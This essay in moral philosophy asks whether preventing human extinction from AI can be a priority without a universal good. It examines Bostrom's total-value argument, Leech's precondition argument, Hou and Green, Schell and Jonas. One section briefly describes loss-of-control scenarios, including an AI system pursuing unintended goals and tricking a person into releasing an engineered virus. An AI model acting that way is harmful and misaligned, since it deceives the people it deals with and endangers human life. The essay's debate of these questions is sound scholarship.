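# Can preventing human extinction from AI be a priority without a universal good?

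## What would it mean to do without a universal good?

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) think it could drive humans extinct, possibly within a decade. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many others signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. International Business Times reprints the statement in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

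People who disagree about God, taxes and the treatment of animals will mostly agree that human extinction would be terrible. But the best-known argument for putting preventing it ahead of other aims rests on a theory of value that many philosophers reject. On that theory, the world is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so the worst thing about extinction is the loss of all the people who would otherwise have been born. Someone who rejects the theory may feel just as sure that humanity must not die out, but it is unclear what argument she can give a person who would rather spend the money on fighting malaria.

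### Why "bad" does not yet mean "first"

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An existential risk, as Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines it, threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Extinction is therefore only one kind of existential catastrophe. Humanity might also survive and stagnate for good, for instance under a stable world regime that blocks new technology, or it might reach advanced technology and put it to miserable use. Nobody need die early in either case. (Bostrom's "humanity" is also wider than the species and could take in much-altered descendants.)

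To call an aim a priority is to say that it should come before most others in attention and resources, which is a much stronger claim than saying the aim is good. Most people think it is bad when a language dies out, but few would pay to save one before paying for a children's hospital. To get from "extinction would be bad" to "preventing it comes first", a person has to know how bad extinction would be compared with other evils, how likely it is, and how much a given effort would reduce the odds.

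Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even someone confident that survival is good still has to settle how good it is, because the answer may decide how much weight the risk deserves against other priorities. Bostrom similarly writes that many moral outlooks support reducing existential risk, but that the priority they give it may vary substantially. He calls it a dominant priority in many theories that add up value across people, and only "a very important concern" in many others. The 2023 signatories didn't ask for first place either, since placing the risk "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war leaves the ranking open.

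### How AI might cause extinction, and how likely experts think it is

Most accounts begin with loss of control. Companies hand AI systems more and more of the work of running things, and a system far more capable than people comes to pursue goals its makers never intended. A common suggestion for how it would kill people is an engineered plague. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines a system tricking a person into making and releasing a virus, while Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks the work is so delicate that the attempt would more likely fail. Estimates of the probability also vary widely. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem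 csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026); the median had been 5% a year before. Those figures need care because only about a tenth of the people invited replied, and the question covered permanent and severe loss of human power as well as extinction. A quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, according to the quartiles in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at the company Anthropic, puts extinction alone at over 10% within ten years. In a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, summarised in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors gave answers of 60–80%, while other respondents called the risk low and others said nobody knows enough to estimate it.

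### Three things "universal good" can mean

An *objective* good is good regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. For example, if kindness to a stray dog is objectively good, it would be good even in a town where everyone enjoyed tormenting the dog.

An *impartial* good is good independently of any particular person's point of view, so everyone has the same reason to promote it. An ambulance dispatcher acts impartially when she sends the only free ambulance to the worst-injured caller, regardless of whose son he is.

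A *shared* good is something that all or nearly all people value, such as clean drinking water. We can identify one by surveying people, without relying on a moral theory.

A person can give up any of these and keep the others. A man who thinks morality is only a matter of human feeling, and who happens to care about everybody equally, does not believe in objective goods. He can still keep the dispatcher's rule, as a rule for himself and anyone who feels as he does. A mother may believe that she ought to save her own child before two strangers' children, and that this would be so even if she stopped caring about the child. She believes in an objective good, but denies that it gives a passer-by the same reason that it gives her. Shared goods need neither belief, since everyone in a village may want the well kept clean for the sake of their own household. Nor does an objective or impartial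 good have to be popular. The early campaigners against slavery thought abolition was good in both those ways when a great many people did not want it.

All three senses appear in the writing on extinction. Bostrom says he wants "an ethically warranted assignment of value" to outcomes, as opposed to a mere record of some particular agent's preferences, which is close to the objective sense. Mogensen uses the impartial sense when he assumes that the good is "agent-neutral", meaning that it reflects no individual's perspective. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length, would base the ethics of the future on a commitment to humanity's future as a vast project "generally shared by the human race".

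"Doing without a universal good" could mean several things, and some of them weaken the case for prevention much more than others.

### The standard case, step by step

Bostrom's argument, which came out in the journal *Global Policy* in 2013, has six steps when laid end to end.

1. A person's life usually has significant positive value.
2. Value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
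3. A life of a given length and quality is worth the same whenever it takes place, and whether the person already exists or has yet to be born.
4. If humanity avoids catastrophe, an enormous number of people could still live.
5. The value of lowering a risk is the size of the loss multiplied by the drop in its probability.
6. So even a minute reduction in existential risk is worth more than any ordinary good.

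The first three steps give, in simplified form, what philosophers call the Total View. On that view one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more value in total. Mogensen writes out the version in which the value is wellbeing. Let uᵢ(x) be the lifetime wellbeing of person i in outcome x. Then x is at least as good as y exactly when

Σ uᵢ(x) ≥ Σ uᵢ(y),

where each sum runs over everyone who ever lives in that outcome. Nothing in the formula marks whether a person is alive today.

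Step 4 gives estimates of how much future life there could be. Bostrom's most cautious figure is 10¹⁶ lives, which assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, each living about a hundred years. If people settle other star systems, he estimates at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. If most future minds run on computers, he estimates 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of this tradition, reports a later estimate of at least 10⁵⁸ digital people in the universe as a whole (Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*).

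Step 5 multiplies the reduction in risk by the number of lives at stake. A reduction of one millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸. Multiplying that by 10¹⁶ lives gives 10⁸, or a hundred million lives, from a change in risk too small for anyone to measure. Bostrom allows only a 1% chance that the digital figure is right, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. He then considers a reduction of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, and values it at a hundred billion times a billion lives. His inputs give 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times more than he states, but the error doesn't affect his conclusion. From these calculations he draws a rule of thumb that he calls maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offers it to people acting from "an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole",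 and says it is not an absolute principle, since there are other moral ends.

Step 1 needs a universal good in the objective sense, or something that serves the same purpose, if the conclusion is to bind people who don't already care. If step 1 only reports preferences, the calculation can guide someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing, but it gives nobody else a reason to act. Steps 2 and 3 need a universal good in the impartial sense. A parent who gives extra weight to her own children, or a citizen who gives extra weight to people already alive, rejects the argument at these steps, whatever she thinks about objectivity. Steps 4 and 5 don't need a universal good. Step 4 depends on physics and demography, and step 5 depends on the theory of rational choice, where Bostrom himself notes unsolved problems about extremely small chances and infinite values.

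No step in the argument needs a shared good, and the argument could be sound even if only one person on Earth accepted it. But acting on it can require cooperation, because some dangers can be prevented only by joint action. Bostrom observes that stopping an arms race or giving up a dangerous line of research may require every state to take part, and a single defector could undo the work of the rest.

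The argument depends most on the second half of step 3. Suppose one programme would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million, and a rival would certainly save 10,000 people. Counting only the 8.3 billion people now alive, the first programme saves 8,300 lives on average, fewer than the rival. If the 10¹⁶ possible lives also count, the average rises to ten billion, a million times as many as the rival saves. Extinction is very bad in both calculations, which differ only in whether the total includes people who might never exist.

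Much of the opposition to the Total View also arises there. The standard objection is Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion". The view implies that, for any population of people with wonderful lives, some larger population would be better even if everyone in it had a life barely worth living. Mogensen thinks this may bear directly on extinction, because humans displace wild animals. If those animals have lives that are just worth living, and enough of them would live if humans were gone, total wellbeing might be higher without humans. He treats that as far from settled, but it means the Total View does not automatically support human survival.

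One repair is to subtract a fixed amount c from each person's wellbeing before adding up, so that a life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above c. This avoids the repugnant conclusion, at least if c is high enough, but it weakens the standard case for preventing extinction, because a vast future of so-so lives below c would make the world worse. Parfit left open whether the future will be good enough. He believed that our descendants "might" make it very good.

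Bostrom also gives a few pages to grounds for preventing extinction other than the Total View, including Adams's shared project, the strong preferences that a catastrophe would frustrate, duties to pass on what earlier generations built, and an argument from uncertainty about what is valuable. He uses them to show that other outlooks would also oppose extinction. But his main argument relies on calculations to make prevention the top priority, and he does none for these other grounds.

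### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

Torres offers a way to sort the alternatives by distinguishing two senses of "extinction." *Going Extinct* is the process of dying out, and *Being Extinct* is the state that follows, in which there are no people. The difference is like that between dying and being dead. A person can dread the pain of dying and feel nothing about being dead, or dread both.

Nearly everyone accepts what Torres calls the consensus view, that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. People disagree about whether it would be bad for any other reason.

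Holders of an *equivalence view* think extinction is bad only insofar as Going Extinct is bad, and that the empty world afterwards doesn't matter morally. Many reach this through a person-affecting view, on which an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone, so failing to create people wrongs no one. Holders of a *further-loss view* think the absence of humanity is an extra loss on top of the deaths. *Pro-extinctionists* think Being Extinct would be better than humanity continuing to exist, but most of them still accept the consensus view and rule out killing anyone to bring it about.

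Two thought experiments show how these positions differ. In the first, everyone on Earth freely decides to have no children, and the species dies out over about 120 years without anyone dying early. People who hold the equivalence view see nothing bad in this. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who held a further-loss view, thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". The pro-extinctionist David Benatar would welcome it, and regards it as the only acceptable way for humanity to end.

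The second is Parfit's. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a larger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because only the war that kills everyone ends human history. Torres graphs the disagreement, with badness rising as the number of deaths rises. At 100%, the line goes flat on the equivalence view, jumps on a further-loss view, and turns downward on the pro-extinctionist view.

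The standard case is an extreme further-loss view, since the jump on its graph is far larger than everything before it. Other further-loss views don't rely on the Total View, such as the view that extinction would leave important human projects unfinished. The classification is also independent of the three senses of universal good. Someone can hold an equivalence view as an objective truth about morality, or mourn an empty future only because she herself is attached to music and mathematics. Someone who gives up an objective or an impartial good could therefore still hold either view, but she would lose the usual reason for treating the further loss as so large.

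Torres holds a qualified equivalence view and is sceptical of the case for AI doom. But Torres still thinks a catastrophe killing more than eight billion people would be so horrendous that there may be very strong reasons to do everything possible to avoid it. On this view, whether preventing it should take priority over fighting malaria depends on the odds and on how many living people the same effort could save elsewhere.

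## Does almost every aim give a reason to prevent extinction?

Someone who donates to fight malaria needs humanity to survive, because otherwise there would be no one to cure. The same is true of people who care about chess, cathedrals or the local football club. The *precondition argument* starts from this observation and holds that survival comes first because no one can value or achieve anything if no one exists.

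In the simplest version of the argument, survival is only a means. People want humanity to continue because their other aims depend on it. If this version works, each person can have a reason to prevent extinction based on whatever she already cares about, without accepting the Total View or any other theory of what is good. Hans Jonas, Jonathan Schell, and Hou and Green have explored a stronger idea, that valuing anything at all commits a person to keeping valuers alive.

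Gavin Leech's *Existential risk as common cause* (2018) presents the argument to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Leech imagines a person who thinks that only art makes life worth living. She might spend her days in galleries, go into finance to fund artists, or campaign for public money for the arts. But nobody can enjoy art once everyone is dead, so Leech thinks she should also pay attention to ways the world might end. His argument has three steps, where G stands for any good.

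1. G is good in itself.
2. The extinction of life would destroy G and prevent any more of it.
3. So reducing existential risk is good, even if only to protect the conditions for G.

To show how general this is, Leech borrows a list of about 150 values from the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, including abundance, friendship, monogamy, punctuality, religion and wisdom. The list also includes envy, crime and racism, so G doesn't have to be admirable. It doesn't have to be popular either, or good in an objective or impartial sense. Someone who cares only about punctuality has a reason to prevent human extinction, even if he thinks punctuality is just his own taste.

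Some aims on the list fit the argument better than others. A world without people has no war or inequality, so extinction defeats the aim of peace or equality only if that aim means peace or equality *among living people*. Nature is also on the list, but a plague that killed only humans would leave the forests standing. Leech's second step is about the extinction of all life, which goes far beyond the extinction of one species.

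Leech is 70% confident in the argument, and he warns that this sort of convergence is often suspicious when people are trying to persuade themselves. He also admits that the argument is independent of a person's goals only *within consequentialism*, the view that the right act is the one that brings about the most good. The argument doesn't settle whether people ought to maximise anything.

### Who escapes

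Leech gives a long list of people who don't have to work on reducing existential risk. Many of them still have an ordinary reason to hope that humanity survives, though they don't have to put preventing extinction first.

Egoists are an example. An egoist cares about his own good, and his own good stops when he dies, so the millions of years of art or friendship that extinction would prevent are no loss to him. But if AI might kill everyone within ten years, it might kill him. He has the same reason to oppose it that he has to oppose his own murder. What he lacks is a reason to spend much on it, because a donation that lowers everyone's risk of death by one in a million lowers his own by only that much, and he could probably do better by driving more carefully. (Leech mentions that the philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks even egoists have to care about what happens after them.)

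"Parochialists", as Leech calls them, think their responsibility to people close to them outweighs their responsibility to any number of distant others. The philosopher David Lewis leaned this way. In a passage quoted in *What Would Lewis Do?*, he objects that even an ethics covering everyone in our world is too universalistic and "a betrayal of our particular affections". A parochial father has a very strong reason to prevent an extinction that would kill his daughter, even though he would put her school fees ahead of the interests of 10¹⁶ possible strangers.

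Nihilists, who think nothing is good or bad, can't accept the first step for any value of G. But they can still *want* things, and extinction can thwart a want as easily as a value.

The exemption for those who *honour* a value without trying to *promote* it probably covers the most people. Leech takes the distinction from the philosopher Philip Pettit. *Consequentialism by Philip Pettit* (2009), a blog summary of one of Pettit's essays, illustrates it with someone who thinks the study of history is the ultimate good. She would honour history by becoming a historian, whereas promoting it would mean doing whatever leads to the most study of history, which might include giving up her own research to raise money.

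Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, prefers the word "instantiate" to "honour" and compares two pacifists. One refuses to use violence even if this leads to more violence overall. The other will fight if fighting reduces the total, for instance in a war that would end all wars. The two kinds of pacifist often agree in practice, but not always. The Quakers and Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War but disagreed over the Second.

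A person honours honesty by telling the truth today. If humanity dies out next century, he will still have told the truth, and he has no duty to ensure that people keep telling it for another billion years. So honesty gives him no reason to work against extinction. Leech allows that such a person might see prevention as a form of generosity or care for others, though he treats this as something of a stretch. But that view seems fairly natural when the people in danger are already alive. Most ethical traditions that tell people not to lie also tell them to help someone who is drowning, and an AI catastrophe would endanger eight billion people. That duty is owed to the people in danger, though, and it doesn't grow with the number who might be born later.

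Pettit sees a problem for people who honour values. Someone who judges that it is right for anyone to keep promises seems to have a reason to want people in general to keep them, and the best way to bring that about may sometimes be to break one. Pettit concludes that people who honour values must treat "right" as giving each person a reason about his own conduct only. Otherwise, they come under pressure to promote those values. But even if they did, they wouldn't necessarily reach Leech's conclusion. They could want everyone who exists to keep their promises without wanting there to be more people who keep promises, and if there were no people, no promises would be broken.

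The same gap can arise for a consequentialist such as Pettit. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* (2024), he finds it more sensible to make people happy than to make happy people. He says that existence is plausibly not a good in itself, and that the case for promoting happiness comes from concern for the people who do or will exist. That leads to an equivalence view of extinction, at least as far as happiness goes. Leech's argument is therefore less general than he suggests, even among consequentialists. A person will count the empty centuries as a loss only if they want more of the good to exist, whether or not anyone would otherwise go without it. Many people feel that way about music or knowledge, but fewer do about, say, pain relief.

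The last group is people who disvalue life. Antinatalists think life is generally bad for those who live it, and absolute negative utilitarians think that only suffering counts, so neither has to see an empty world as a loss. One commenter on Leech's post objected that negative utilitarians would still want to reduce existential risk, because disasters that might kill everyone are more likely to kill some people and leave the rest in misery, and because if humans died out, suffering might evolve again with no one around to relieve it. Leech replied that for absolute negative utilitarians this only means that human extinction isn't enough, since the best outcome would be the end of the whole universe. He added that almost no negative utilitarian wants that, which he took as a sign that their values are more complicated than the theory.

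Leech also considers deep ecologists who think the Earth would be better off without us. They would have to hope for a catastrophe that kills every human and spares other life, and he thinks they should still oppose anything that would kill both. Another commenter offered them a reason to keep humans around. The brightening sun will probably make the Earth too hot for animals and plants in 500 million to a billion years, and people could delay this by putting reflective material in space. Leech doubted that this would persuade many deep ecologists, because he thinks they value the course of nature without human interference, even if it ends in a dead planet.

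### Extinction would also end every evil

The most troubling objection in the comments is that the same argument also supports extinction. Oesterheld's list includes suffering, pain and racism, which most people regard as bad. For a bad thing B, the three steps become: B is bad in itself; extinction would end B and prevent any more of it; so extinction is good, at least in that respect. This version is as independent of anyone's particular values as the original, because nearly everyone hates something that only living beings can do or undergo.

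Leech accepted the point but asked how many people have one of these evils as their *primary* concern. This doesn't answer the objection, because a concern doesn't have to be primary to count. A person who cares about both music and cruelty has one reason to want humanity to continue and another to want it to end. The commenter replied that even more people have something on their list of evils, and that they agree about the evils more than about the goods, so the question is how strong the reasons on each side are.

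Leech then made a better reply, that most people aren't antinatalists, so presumably they think the good in life outweighs the bad, unless they haven't thought about it enough. This is partly right, since people who have children and hope for grandchildren don't usually behave as if the world would be better empty. But a couple can decide to have a baby without any view about whether the next million years will contain more joy than torture. Leech himself thinks there is some chance that the future will be bad on balance, for example if people spread wild ecosystems to other planets or run detailed simulations of minds that can suffer. He says these could "flip the sign" on extinction for him if they became likely enough.

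The reversal is much weaker as a case for letting an AI catastrophe happen soon, because the killing would itself be one of the largest evils in history. It is a stronger objection to claims about the far future, because anyone who counts both goods and evils needs a view about which will be larger, and the three steps don't provide one.

### From a reason to a priority

People often make a stronger form of the precondition argument when they talk about AI. A 2026 study asked experts how people could become more resilient as AI changes their lives. Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher and professor at the University of Montreal who runs the nonprofit Evitable, objected that asking this took humanity's survival for granted. He made Leech's argument with resilience as the good, calling for extinction risk to be "an overriding priority" because "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless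 if humanity goes extinct".

How strong a reason an aim gives to prevent extinction depends on how likely extinction is and how much the aim would lose. A restaurant needs a roof to serve dinner, but an owner whose roof is sound spends her money on food. If there is a 50% chance that humanity will die out soon, a flood wall built to last a century loses roughly half its expected value, while work that helps people this year loses very little. Krueger's case for putting extinction prevention first depends on his other claims. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence in every area in about five years unless something changes, and he thinks that extinction could be more likely than not and that an international ban on developing more powerful AI would reduce the risk.

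Leech sees the same gap. He says his argument is interesting only if it shows that preventing extinction is "most important" and not just "good". This requires that extinction be fairly likely fairly soon, and that people be able to do something about it. He thinks one lifetime of promoting a good directly is unlikely to outweigh all future instances of it, at least for a consequentialist who gives reasonable weight to future lives.

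A small calculation shows how much depends on that last condition. Suppose the art lover values only art, and the world produces one unit of it a year. She can give her money to a project that cuts the risk of imminent extinction by one in a million, or spend it directly on art, which adds a thousandth of one year's output. If she counts N future years, the project is worth N × 10⁻⁶ units to her and the direct spending is worth 10⁻³. Prevention wins only if

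N × 10⁻⁶ > 10⁻³, that is, if N > 1,000.

If she counts the billion years Earth might stay habitable, prevention is worth a million times as much as the direct spending. If she is an egoist who cares only about art she will live to see, and she has 50 years left, direct spending is worth 20 times as much as prevention. Even if she isn't an egoist but cares 1% less about each year than about the year before it, the whole future counts for about as much as 100 years, and she should still fund the artists. If a more effective project cut the risk by one in 10,000, she would need to count only ten years, and even the egoist would choose prevention.

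To count more than 1,000 years at full weight, the art lover has to value art the way Bostrom values wellbeing, so that a painting made in the year 3500 is worth as much as one made tomorrow. Most art lovers probably don't think this way, and the fact that art requires human survival gives them no reason to start.

The number of years also depends on what happens after the danger passes. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves points out that humanity will go extinct eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so prevention can only delay extinction. If some other disaster is likely to wipe out humanity within 500 years, the art lover's project would gain too few years to be worthwhile.

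Leech originally exempted people who were more than 99% sure that extinction won't happen. He dropped this exemption because the philosopher Toby Ord argued that if extinction is very unlikely, the future is probably very long, so there is more to protect. But a lower risk also leaves less risk to remove. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1% every year, so that humanity can expect about 100 more years. Removing a tenth of this year's risk gains 0.1% of 100 years, or a tenth of a year of art. If the yearly chance is instead 0.01%, humanity can expect 10,000 years, but removing a tenth of this year's risk still gains a tenth of a year. In this simple model, confidence that extinction is unlikely doesn't change the case for preventing it for someone who counts all years equally, but weakens the case for someone who discounts later years.

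Someone who cares about the next billion years could also spend her money on things other than preventing extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that people who care equally about all times should also try to influence values, institutions and the distribution of power, because the coming century might settle these for a very long time. For the art lover, a permanent world government that suppressed half of all art would be half as bad as extinction, so cutting the chance of that by two in a million would be worth the same to her as cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million, however many years she cares about.

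So nearly everyone has some reason to want extinction prevented, but whether it should come before their other aims depends on how far ahead they look, how likely extinction is, and how much their own effort would change the odds. Leech is least sure about the effect of effort, since humanity has never attempted a century-long project that it had only one chance to get right. One commenter thought that many people outside effective altruism put the risk below 1% because they trust others to deal with it, and so prefer to work on problems closer to their own lives. That may be a reasonable division of labour if others are in fact dealing with it. Leech also notes that most people will neither become technical researchers nor go into government, so they can help mainly by giving money. If the organisations working to prevent extinction had more money than they could use, the art lover could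 go back to funding artists.

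## Does valuing anything commit us to keeping valuers alive?

The art lover could decide to fund artists because she valued human survival only as a means to art. Some writers think she has misunderstood her own position. They argue that valuing requires someone to do it, so anyone who values anything is already committed to keeping valuers in existence. If they are right, she has this commitment no matter how many years of art survival would add, and so do the egoist and the man who only wants to tell the truth himself.

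### Is it a contradiction to want valuing to end?

The shortest version of the argument comes from work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Developers often train language models to be helpful, harmless and honest. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (Hou and Green, 2023) objects that these words are too vague until someone says what counts as help or harm, and proposes five values to define them. Each is something a human group needs to avoid dying out. The group has to survive now, and it has to last across generations by raising children and not wrecking the environment. It needs society, because nobody can live for long in complete isolation, and education, because skilled people die and others must replace them. It also needs enough true beliefs to survive, since people with false beliefs about food may eat poison.

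Hou and Green claim to prove each value by showing that its opposite leads to an absurdity (*reductio ad absurdum*). For survival, the proof goes roughly like this.

1. Humans are the only creatures we know of that can make moral evaluations.
2. If humans went extinct, all valuing would end.
3. So someone who values human extinction values there being no valuing.
4. Valuing not valuing is a contradiction.

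They defend the other four values in the same way. A group that sought isolation or falsehood would soon die, so its members would be valuing the end of valuing.

The problem is in step 4. Suppose the members of a chess club vote to dissolve it. They need a club to hold the vote, but they don't contradict themselves by choosing not to have one afterward. Similarly, someone who hopes humanity will die out now values a future in which no one values anything. He would contradict himself only if he also claimed to value nothing today. David Benatar, who would welcome a peaceful end to the species, may be badly wrong, but this argument doesn't show that he is incoherent.

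Even if the proof were sound, it wouldn't show that preventing extinction should be a priority. A person can fail to value survival by valuing extinction or by not caring much either way, and the reductio applies only to the first. A donor who would rather fight malaria than reduce the risk from AI doesn't value extinction, so the four steps give her no reason to donate differently.

Hou and Green draw on Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about the dangers of modern technology. On their reading, Immanuel Kant took the existence of people for granted when he built his ethics, and Jonas saw that it lacked a prior principle that people must exist. But Jonas denied that logic could supply this principle. Kant's test for an action was whether a person could will, without contradiction, that everyone follow the same rule. A lying promise fails the test, because if everyone made lying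 promises no one would believe them. Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, finds that human extinction passes the test. He sees no contradiction in humanity coming to an end, or in present people securing their happiness in a way that prevents later people from existing. Sacrificing the present for the future is equally consistent, and differs only in that the generations continue. Jonas concludes that the duty to keep them going must come from outside the series of generations, and that "its ultimate grounding can only be metaphysical", meaning that it needs a theory of what exists and why its existence matters.

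Hou and Green's argument also has a more modest reading. At one point they write that human groups must strive for the five values or "they cannot last", which is a claim about what groups need in order to last. Someone trying to align an AI system with human values presumably wants there to be humans for it to serve, so it would be absurd for *that* person to choose extinction as the target. People with very different moral theories could accept this argument, but it depends on the person already wanting humans to exist.

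### What a necessary condition is worth

A necessary condition of something good need not be good. A firefighter's courage depends on there being fires, and nobody can forgive unless someone has done wrong. We admire courage and forgiveness, but we don't start fires so that firefighters can be brave. So it isn't enough to give up the claim about contradiction and argue more simply that people must be valuable because everything valuable depends on them. Even when a condition is worth protecting, like the restaurant's roof, it may get all its value from what it makes possible. If that is how people are valuable, we return to Leech's argument and the question of how much future art the art lover wants.

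Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), a book about nuclear war, offers a way to resist this. Fires are a condition of one good, but people are a condition of every good, and Schell thinks this puts them in a different category. He starts from the same observation as Krueger. Since all human aims presuppose human existence, protecting that existence might seem to deserve all our energy. But people also want to be free, prosperous and justly treated, so they have to weigh survival against those aims, and Schell asks what scale they could use. We call a tool useful if it serves somebody. We call a society just if its members stand in the right relations to one another. Even the common good assumes a community whose good it is. None of these standards can tell us what it is worth for there to be people in the first place. It makes no sense to ask how useful humanity is, because nobody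 stands outside humanity for it to be useful to. (Schell also rejects the idea of a god or an alien who looks down and records the loss, because that slips a survivor into the story.)

Schell thinks worth comes from humanity, which is "the measurer, and is himself measureless", so he won't say that humanity is valuable in the way that justice and beauty are. He infers that we must never place anything in human life above human life as a whole. Sacrificing the species for liberty, for example, would destroy liberty too.

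That comparison is convincing against someone who would destroy humanity for a human good, but less so against someone who would only run a small risk of destroying it. People accept small risks to things they value, as when they cook with gas in houses they love. Schell addresses such risks in *The Fate of the Earth*, where he argues that the stake is infinite, humanly speaking, and that a fraction of infinity is still infinity. On that view, we have no right to gamble and should treat even a possibility of extinction as if it were certain.

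But the point about standards doesn't show that the stakes are infinite, just as a ruler's inability to measure its own length doesn't make it infinitely long. If no standard of worth applies to humanity, we can't call humanity infinitely valuable either.

Infinite stakes would also be a poor guide to priorities. Suppose one project cuts the chance of extinction by one in ten and another by one in a million. If extinction is an infinite loss, both projects have infinite expected value, so a donor can't use expected value to choose between them. Fighting malaria would have infinite expected value too if it lowered the risk even slightly, perhaps because a child it saved grew up to work on AI safety.

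What remains of Schell's argument is closer to a rule against risking extinction than a reason to make preventing it a priority. Under that rule, governments should not stake the species on a cause, and we could apply the same rule to an AI company that accepted a 10% chance of extinction in exchange for new medicines and wealth. But it doesn't settle how much a person who endangers no one should spend on prevention. Schell also wrote that nothing would justify committing crimes to prevent extinction, and he worried that governments would use human survival as a pretext for repression. He saw an early example in the 1970s thaw between the United States and the Soviet Union, when the Soviet authorities accused their critics of wrecking the thaw.

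### Jonas's argument from purpose

Jonas wanted a duty that holds for everyone. He worded his new imperative in four ways, one of which is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". In 1972, though, he admitted that he did not know how to justify it. In his view, modern science had led people to see first nature and then human beings as having no value in themselves, which left nothing to base a norm on. He wondered whether an ethics able to cope with modern technology would need the idea of the sacred, which science had done the most to destroy.

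Jonas gave his fuller answer in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. The Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* traces the argument, which begins with ordinary experience. When a woman walks to the shop because she wants bread, her purpose is part of what moves her legs. She is also a product of evolution, and Jonas assumes that nature makes no radical leaps, so he infers that purpose must run through nature in weaker forms, mostly without consciousness. He sees it most clearly in metabolism. Unlike a stone, which can last by staying as it is, a living thing must keep replacing its own matter or die, so even a bacterium is constantly working to keep itself going.

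Jonas then moves from purpose to value. An organism's survival matters to the organism, and Jonas thinks it is better for there to be beings with something at stake than for there to be none. Chernilo (2017) explains in *Responsibility* that Jonas presents this as an axiom. Anyone who rejected it would have to adopt what Jonas calls a "purpose-denying purpose", the goal that there should be no goals.

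Jonas's last step goes from value to duty. Living things ought to exist, but they are easy to harm, and technology has given humans the power to harm all of them, so people have a duty to protect them. His model is a newborn baby, whose need for care obliges its parents whether or not they agreed to it. Humans have a special place because only they can take responsibility for anything. Without them, no one would have duties, so Jonas thinks human responsibility includes ensuring that responsible beings continue to exist.

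If this argument worked, it would bind everyone, since a bacterium's purposes don't depend on anybody's opinion of them. But every step is hard to accept. Birds evolved from animals that couldn't fly, but that doesn't show that those ancestors had a faint kind of flight. A tapeworm works at staying alive too, and few people conclude that it is good for there to be tapeworms. Jonas could say that it is good but outweighed by other goods, but then we need to know how much each good weighs, and the axiom doesn't provide weights. The argument about a purpose-denying purpose has the same weakness as Hou and Green's reductio, because the chess club can make it its last purpose to have no more purposes. However, Jonas called such a purpose a paradox and had already conceded that extinction involves no contradiction.

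It is also unclear why the value of life in general should favour human life. A plague that killed only humans would leave most living things alive, and many of them would do better. Jonas replies that nature would lose the only beings who can take responsibility for it. But much of the need for that responsibility comes from the damage people can do, so his reply seems a little like preserving a danger for the sake of those who guard against it. To avoid this objection, he has to hold that the capacity for responsibility is good in itself, even when there is nothing for it to prevent, and this is the kind of objective good the sceptic doubts.

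Wolff (2009), in *Responsibility in an Era of Modern Technology and Nihilism, Part 1*, points out that Jonas himself concedes in the book that the obligation is hard to justify in theory, and may be impossible to justify without religion. Wolff thinks the metaphysical foundation fails and proposes a reading that does without it, building on a myth Jonas composed in which God gives up his power at the creation and leaves the fate of the world open. A myth can help people see what they stand to lose, even though it proves nothing. Wolff also cites the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis, who suggested reading Jonas's ethics as an appeal that uses both arguments and images to change people's attitudes.

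This is probably the best defence of Jonas for readers who don't believe in objective goods. A father doesn't need a theory of purpose in nature before he picks up a crying baby, and an appeal might move people whom a proof wouldn't persuade. But this defence gives up much of what Jonas wanted. As Wolff notes, he regarded an ethics based only on subjective feeling as a form of nihilism, so by his own standard an appeal that people are free to ignore doesn't justify anything. The baby is also an awkward model for the duty to prevent extinction, because it already exists and its need for food gives nobody a reason to have another baby.

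### Who has the duty?

Hou and Green write that humans need to survive, and illustrate this with food, shelter and health. But these are needs of individual people. If everyone chose to have no children, the species would die out even though no one lacked them. Hou and Green partly recognise this, since they say their values apply to groups and not everyone has to reproduce. But if no particular person has to reproduce, it is hard to say who would be doing wrong if nobody reproduced.

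A natural reply is that groups can have duties that none of their members has. A fishing village may have a duty to keep a lifeboat crew even though no particular villager has to join it. Similarly, Jonas addresses his imperative to public policy because private conduct rarely has effects on the scale it concerns. But the village needs a crew because some of its sailors might drown, so the comparison holds only if the species' survival would also protect someone.

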